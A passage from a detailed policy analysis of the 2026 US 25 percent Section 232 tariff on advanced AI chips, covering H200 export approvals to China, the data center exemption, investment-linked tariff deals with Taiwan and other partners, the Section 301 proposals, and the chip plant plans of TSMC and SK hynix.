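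The administration has two possible answers to this objection. First, a chip in transit literally fits Commerce's December finding about AI chips that do not help build the American supply chain. Second, the duty makes sales to China less profitable, which could leave more chips for American buyers. The second is the stronger economic argument, although the license conditions already require exporters to put American customers first. The objection would probably do less well in court than the constitutional one, because the Federal Circuit rarely questions a President's findings under Section 232.

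### Licenses and shipments in 2026

BIS approved far more chips than China received. On November 19, 2026, Republican Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that the law normally keeps confidential (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

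Nvidia received approval to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to the search company Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. AMD received approval to sell 75,000 each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, so the ByteDance and Tencent groups could each buy up to 150,000 chips from the two suppliers. The records are dated May 11 and mark these transactions "Approved, not shipped".

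All four Chinese companies that the committee singled out are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Being on that list does not by itself bar a company from receiving American exports, but selling these companies AI chips is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping the chips out of military hands.

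Other reports raise doubts about how carefully BIS checked the buyers. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a reprint of the *New York Times* investigation, describes New Matrix, a company BIS had cleared to assemble H200s into computers. Its listed address in Beijing was empty, and the industrial park's managers had no record of the company. Its owners had ties to a private equity fund that the United States had blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts who examined the records thought New Matrix might be a front for companies linked to the fund, though there is no evidence that it passed on any chips.

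Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. He sometimes did so over other agencies' objections, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026).

Few H200s had reached China by summer. On July 14 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). H200 shipments to China-based customers brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter ending in July, according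 to AiSeek's summary.

China's own restrictions were the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China required a license for each H200 import and made companies keep most of their American-approved chips outside the mainland. Most would have to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips sent there still need an American license. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reported that by November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licenses.

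Judging by these numbers, the duty has raised little money so far. At the assumed value of $30,000 per chip, the duty on the 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August would have been about $150 million. If every approved chip were shipped and taxed at that value, the total would be about $6.6 billion.

### Influence and computing power

Supporters of the sales argue that export bans hand the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. If Chinese developers build their software around Nvidia's chips, switching to a domestic supplier becomes difficult, and American technology remains the standard. The sales also bring in revenue that Nvidia can spend on research. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo called it implausible that China's military would depend on American technology, according to AiSeek.

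Opponents argue that the chips would strengthen a military rival. The Vibes reported that Eric Hirschhorn, a former senior Commerce official, called it "a terrible mistake" to trade national security for commercial advantage. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,370. By TPP, the 75,000 H200s that BIS approved for Alibaba have as much computing power as 500,000 H20s, or about 33,000 of Nvidia's B200s. The H200's advantage is smaller for work that depends on memory speed, such as generating text, because its bandwidth is 4,800 GB/s, compared with 4,000 GB/s for the H20.

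Events in 2026 weakened the argument for selling chips to gain influence over China more than the argument for caution about selling them. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but Beijing limited imports and promoted domestic alternatives, and it could do so again whenever American chips threatened its own industry. Those limits also kept the military risk small for the time being. But if Beijing relaxed them, hundreds of thousands of chips could arrive under licenses that BIS has already approved, and the United States could not easily get them back.

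The 25 percent duty does not help much with either concern. It either makes Nvidia's chips more expensive relative to Chinese ones or cuts the profit that is supposed to pay for American research. It does not make the chips any less useful to the Chinese military. It also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that BIS is supposed to judge on security grounds.

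## The data center exemption and the plan for broader tariffs in 2026

Most companies that import an H200 to use in the United States do not pay the 25 percent tariff. The January proclamation, as printed in the Federal Register, exempts covered chips and the products containing them for seven uses in the United States:

- data centers
- repairs and replacements
- research and development
- startups
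- consumer products outside data centers, including gaming, personal computers, workstations and cars
- civil industrial uses outside data centers, such as factory robots
- the public sector

The Secretary of Commerce can exempt any other use that he decides would strengthen the American technology supply chain or the country's capacity to make products containing chips. He can consider whatever factors he thinks relevant.

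### Who qualifies

The data center exemption applies only to a "U.S. data center", defined as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI training, inference (running a trained model), simulation or synthetic data generation. An H200 chip and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts could run roughly 77,000 H200s, not counting cooling. At an assumed $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $2.3 billion.

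A large bank that put 2,000 H200s into an existing server room would fall far short of this. It might still avoid the tariff by using the chips for research and development, which the proclamation defines broadly enough to include designing and improving services. If it used the chips only to run a customer chatbot, it would probably owe 25 percent, or $15 million at the same assumed price. It is less clear whether a large existing data center qualifies when it replaces old chips without drawing more power.

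A "startup" is any "emerging growth company" under securities law, which broadly means a company with annual revenue below $1.235 billion that has not been public for more than about five years. OpenAI and Anthropic earn too much to qualify, though they mostly rely on very large data centers.

Importers claim an exemption by declaring the goods under the matching tariff heading. Commerce can also require certificates stating how the buyer will use the chips.

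### Did the exemption shield $143 billion of imports?

In August, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that the data center exemption had let $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the United States in the first half of 2026 with little or no tariff paid. In trade statistics, a processing unit is the main body of a computer, such as a server, rather than a chip.

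These imports incurred little of the tariff, probably mainly because most of them would have fallen outside it even without the exemption. Nvidia's B200 is outside the tariff's two performance bands, so a server full of B200s would not incur the tariff even if it were not going to a data center. An ordinary server without AI accelerators would not incur it either. The exemption saved money only on servers containing the H200, the MI325X or something very similar, and by 2026 Nvidia was mainly selling newer chips.

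The exemption would have saved importers $35.8 billion in six months if every one of those computers had contained a covered chip, and about $3.6 billion if a tenth of them by value had. Customs records should show the actual share, because importers declare goods outside the bands under one heading and goods for data centers under another.

If Trump ended the exemption without also widening the bands, the tariff still wouldn't apply to most new AI servers.

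### Tariff relief in exchange for investment

On January 15, 2026, the day the tariff took effect, the United States and Taiwan announced a trade agreement. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI, and Taiwan's government would provide credit guarantees for another $250 billion. The United States would cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent and let companies that build American chip plants import a limited quantity of chips free of Section 232 duties.

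While a plant is under construction, its owner can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

For example, a Taiwanese company building a U.S. plant that will process 20,000 wafers a month could import the chips from 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction, and from 30,000 after the plant opened. The plant's own output would make up the difference, so the company could still supply American customers with 50,000 wafers' worth a month without paying the duty. If it sold them 60,000 wafers' worth, the last 10,000 would be over the limit, although the agreement promises a reduced rate on the excess during construction.

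The quota will be worth little unless Trump imposes a broader tariff, since the current one does not apply to most Taiwanese chips. It could also be hard to administer. TSMC would earn the quota, but many of its chips enter the country inside servers that other companies assemble and import, so customs would need a way to pass TSMC's allowance on to those companies.

South Korea, Japan and the European Union had negotiated their own protection in 2025, before there was a chip tariff:

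| Partner | Investment in the United States | Promised treatment under Section 232 chip tariffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | $250 billion from companies, plus $250 billion in credit guarantees | Duty-free quota tied to new American plants |
| South Korea | $350 billion | Terms no worse than those of a later deal covering at least as much chip trade |
| Japan | $550 billion | A rate no higher than any other partner's |
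| European Union | $600 billion expected from companies | A total rate of no more than 15 percent |

South Korea's clause in practice refers to Taiwan, so Samsung and SK hynix, the two large Korean memory makers, could ask for similar quotas. A European chipmaker, by contrast, would get the 15 percent cap without building anything in the United States. If Trump set the general rate at 100 percent, European chips would have a large advantage over Taiwanese chips above the quota, and Japan could demand 15 percent too. If Trump kept these promises, he would give up more leverage and revenue the higher he set the general rate.

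### After the Supreme Court's tariff ruling

Trump negotiated these deals while his broad country tariffs were based on IEEPA, and trading partners promised investment partly to lower those tariffs. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize the President to impose tariffs.

The ruling made Section 232 more important as a source of pressure. The quickest substitute for IEEPA, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, allows tariffs of up to 15 percent for 150 days, unless Congress extends them. Section 232 has neither limit, and the administration had already completed an investigation of semiconductors under it.

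The Court left Section 232 in place, and no court had blocked the chip tariff by December 6, 2026. A broader tariff would probably lead to more lawsuits, because many importers of laptops and car parts, unlike Nvidia and AMD, do not depend on Commerce for export licenses.

### From the July deadline to Lutnick's September interview

The January proclamation required Commerce to update the President by July 1 on the market for chips used in American data centers, so that he could decide whether to change the tariff. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reported on August 27 that the update was still unpublished. The proclamation does not require Commerce to publish it, so Trump may have received it on time.

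Section 232's 180-day negotiating period ended on July 13. Trump could then take further action where talks had not produced an agreement. The proclamation had already described the January tariff as part of a "plan of action, with adjustments over time". That wording resembles the reasoning the Federal Circuit accepted in *Transpacific* when it upheld a later increase in the steel tariff on Turkey.

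On August 27, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* summarized a POLITICO report based on eight unnamed sources. According to the report, the administration was considering duties on products made with chips, including laptops, gaming consoles and data center servers. Four of the sources said that Lutnick wanted to limit each company's duty-free imports according to how much it had committed to produce in the United States. Commerce officials had privately indicated that the January exemptions for data centers, research, startups and consumer devices might not carry over to the new duties. Officials were also discussing a phase-in period, and the plan could still change substantially.

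According to Yonhap's *Lutnick* (2026), the administration also considered setting separate rates and quotas for each country, with guidance for its major chipmakers. In a CNBC interview on September 2, Lutnick confirmed that the administration was working on new chip tariffs and that he favored linking relief to investment. "If you build here, you don't pay," he said, adding that other companies should expect to pay. He compared the plan to the tariff relief the administration had given drug companies for making innovative medicines in the United States and agreeing to "most-favored-nation" terms.

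Lutnick gave no rate, date or list of products. His slogan also leaves out the companies that would bear much of the cost. TSMC can earn relief by building a plant in Arizona, but data center owners don't make chips, so their relief would depend on whether their suppliers qualified.

### What ending the exemption might cost

In June 2026 CCIA, the technology trade association that had asked Commerce for a narrower investigation, published an estimate of the effects of applying the 25 percent rate to data centers. Stan reported that CCIA estimated the change would cost about $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs, and that roughly $450 billion of planned capacity would be cancelled, delayed or built abroad.

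CCIA has an obvious interest in the result. Its members include Amazon, Google and Meta, which are among the largest buyers of AI servers.

The $90 billion is plausible only for a much broader tariff than the current one. Hsiao puts imports of processing units at an annual rate of about $286 billion in the first half of 2026. A 25 percent duty on all of them would raise about $72 billion a year. Ending the exemption but keeping the technical bands would raise a small part of that, because it would mainly affect H200s and MI325Xs.

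The $72 billion that companies would pay in duties is also different from the loss to the economy, because the government would receive that money and could spend it or cut other taxes. The economy loses when companies respond by building fewer data centers or building them in more expensive ways. How much they would cut back is the hardest thing to predict, particularly when demand for AI computing is growing quickly. A related problem is that the $450 billion figure combines projects that would be canceled with projects that would only be delayed.

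There is no good independent figure to compare with CCIA's. ITIF modeled a tariff on all imported chips, so its estimates cover phones and cars as well as data centers.

The administration has publicly answered the industry by saying the tariffs will be targeted, as Lutnick did on CNBC a week after POLITICO reported technology companies' warnings that new chip tariffs could ruin American hopes of leading in AI. That answer does not address timing. Data center owners are buying servers now, while a chip plant that starts construction today will take years to open. A long phase-in would help, as would a generous quota for companies still building plants, like the one in the Taiwan agreement. If Commerce did neither and also dropped the exemption, the cost would fall mainly on the AI industry, which the January tariff was designed to spare.

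### The Section 301 proposals of November

While the Section 232 plan was on hold, the administration moved to replace the country tariffs it had lost in court. On November 25, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) determined under Section 301 that 14 economies had contributed to excess manufacturing capacity in ways that burden American commerce.

The proposed maximum rates run from 15 percent for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and the European Union to 35 percent for Vietnam, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). China's would be 20 percent on most goods. The 15 percent rates match the ceilings those partners negotiated while the IEEPA tariffs were in place.

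For Taiwan, the proposal exempts chips, chipmaking equipment, computers and servers. 三立新聞網's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記*, a Taiwanese news report, adds that USTR kept open an alternative of up to 25 percent.

Most South Korean goods are already subject to a 12.5 percent tariff from an earlier Section 301 case about forced labor, so the new tariff could add up to 2.5 points, according to Yonhap's *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). Lee (2026) reported in *Korea challenges US claims of state-led manufacturing overcapacity* that the rate could rise to 25 percent if consultations fail or South Korea does not keep its commitments. South Korea's trade ministry replied that companies' own investment decisions and market demand determine what the country's factories produce.

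USTR treats semiconductors as one of South Korea's main problem industries but leaves them out of the proposed tariff. It does so because chips come under Section 232 instead, according to 안 (2026) in South Korea's *Electronic Times*. The Section 232 tariff covers hardly any Korean chips, so neither tariff would apply to an ordinary Samsung memory chip, at least until the broader plan takes effect.

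In *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, a CSIS commentary, Gundermann (2026) argued that the proposed tariffs would hurt American efforts to address global excess capacity. USTR will accept comments until January 5, 2027, and begin hearings on January 25.

### Trump's visit to TSMC, and what is in force

On December 4, Trump spoke at the groundbreaking for the fifth phase of TSMC's Arizona campus. "I impose historic tariffs to reward companies who built their factories here," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion* (2026).

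Reports of the event disagree about how much TSMC has promised. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported that chief executive C.C. Wei had announced another $100 billion, for a potential total of $365 billion. But *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab* (Faisal, 2026) attributed the larger total to Trump and reported that TSMC still gave its total as $265 billion. *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (Associated Press, 2026) also gave the lower figure. TSMC had already added $100 billion in July, so Trump may have counted that increase twice.

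The tariffs contributed to TSMC's investment, but it is hard to say how much. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the July increase to the agreement with Taiwan, whose duty-free quota rewards such expansion. However, TSMC chose Arizona in 2020 and had committed $65 billion there before Trump returned to office, with $6.6 billion in support from the Biden administration. The Associated Press's *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026) links the later growth to demand for AI chips, which would have given TSMC a reason to expand even without tariffs.

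On the same day, at a defense forum in California, Trump threatened tariffs of 100, 200 or 300 percent, depending on the industry, on foreign companies that sell in the United States without building plants there. The tariffs would end once a company's American plant started production, according to 愛傳媒's *川普再祭300％關稅威脅！不赴美設廠就課重稅 韓國半導體業首當其衝* (2026). Trump also said he wanted the United States to regain almost half of the world's chipmaking. Rates that high would break the promises to Japan and the European Union if he applied them to their chips.

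None of this had changed the law by December 6, 2026. January's 25 percent tariff was still the only Section 232 tariff aimed at chips, and all seven exemptions still applied. The tariff did not apply to other chips, chipmaking equipment, or ordinary laptops, consoles and servers. The tariff offset program did not exist yet, and the November Section 301 tariffs were still proposals.

### Solidigm's New York plants

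Solidigm, an American subsidiary of SK hynix, has dropped a plan to spend about $45 billion on two plants in Marcy, New York, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026). The plants would have made NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when a device is switched off. The tariffs are supposed to attract this kind of investment.

SK hynix wanted to expand its NAND factory in Dalian, China, and use some of the revenue to help pay for the New York plants. The expansion needed more American-made chipmaking equipment, which SK hynix could not ship to Dalian without export licenses. The U.S. government has not granted them.

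The export controls therefore cut off money that might have gone into an American factory. A tariff threat makes building in the United States more attractive compared with importing, but the company still has to finance the plant without that money.

Export controls may be only part of the explanation. In October SK hynix, citing market volatility, postponed Solidigm's stock market listing, which could have been another source of funds. SK hynix also says that Solidigm is still reviewing ways to expand and has not made a decision, 愛傳媒 reported.

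Officials could reasonably decide that withholding the licenses was worth losing two plants in New York, because a larger Dalian factory would have put more advanced American equipment in China, which the export controls exist to prevent. But the same department runs the export controls and the tariff plan, and companies deciding where to build have to consider both. SK hynix is still building a $4 billion plant in Indiana, but it will package high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI accelerators, rather than make the NAND chips planned for New York. The company expects mass production there in the second half of 2029.
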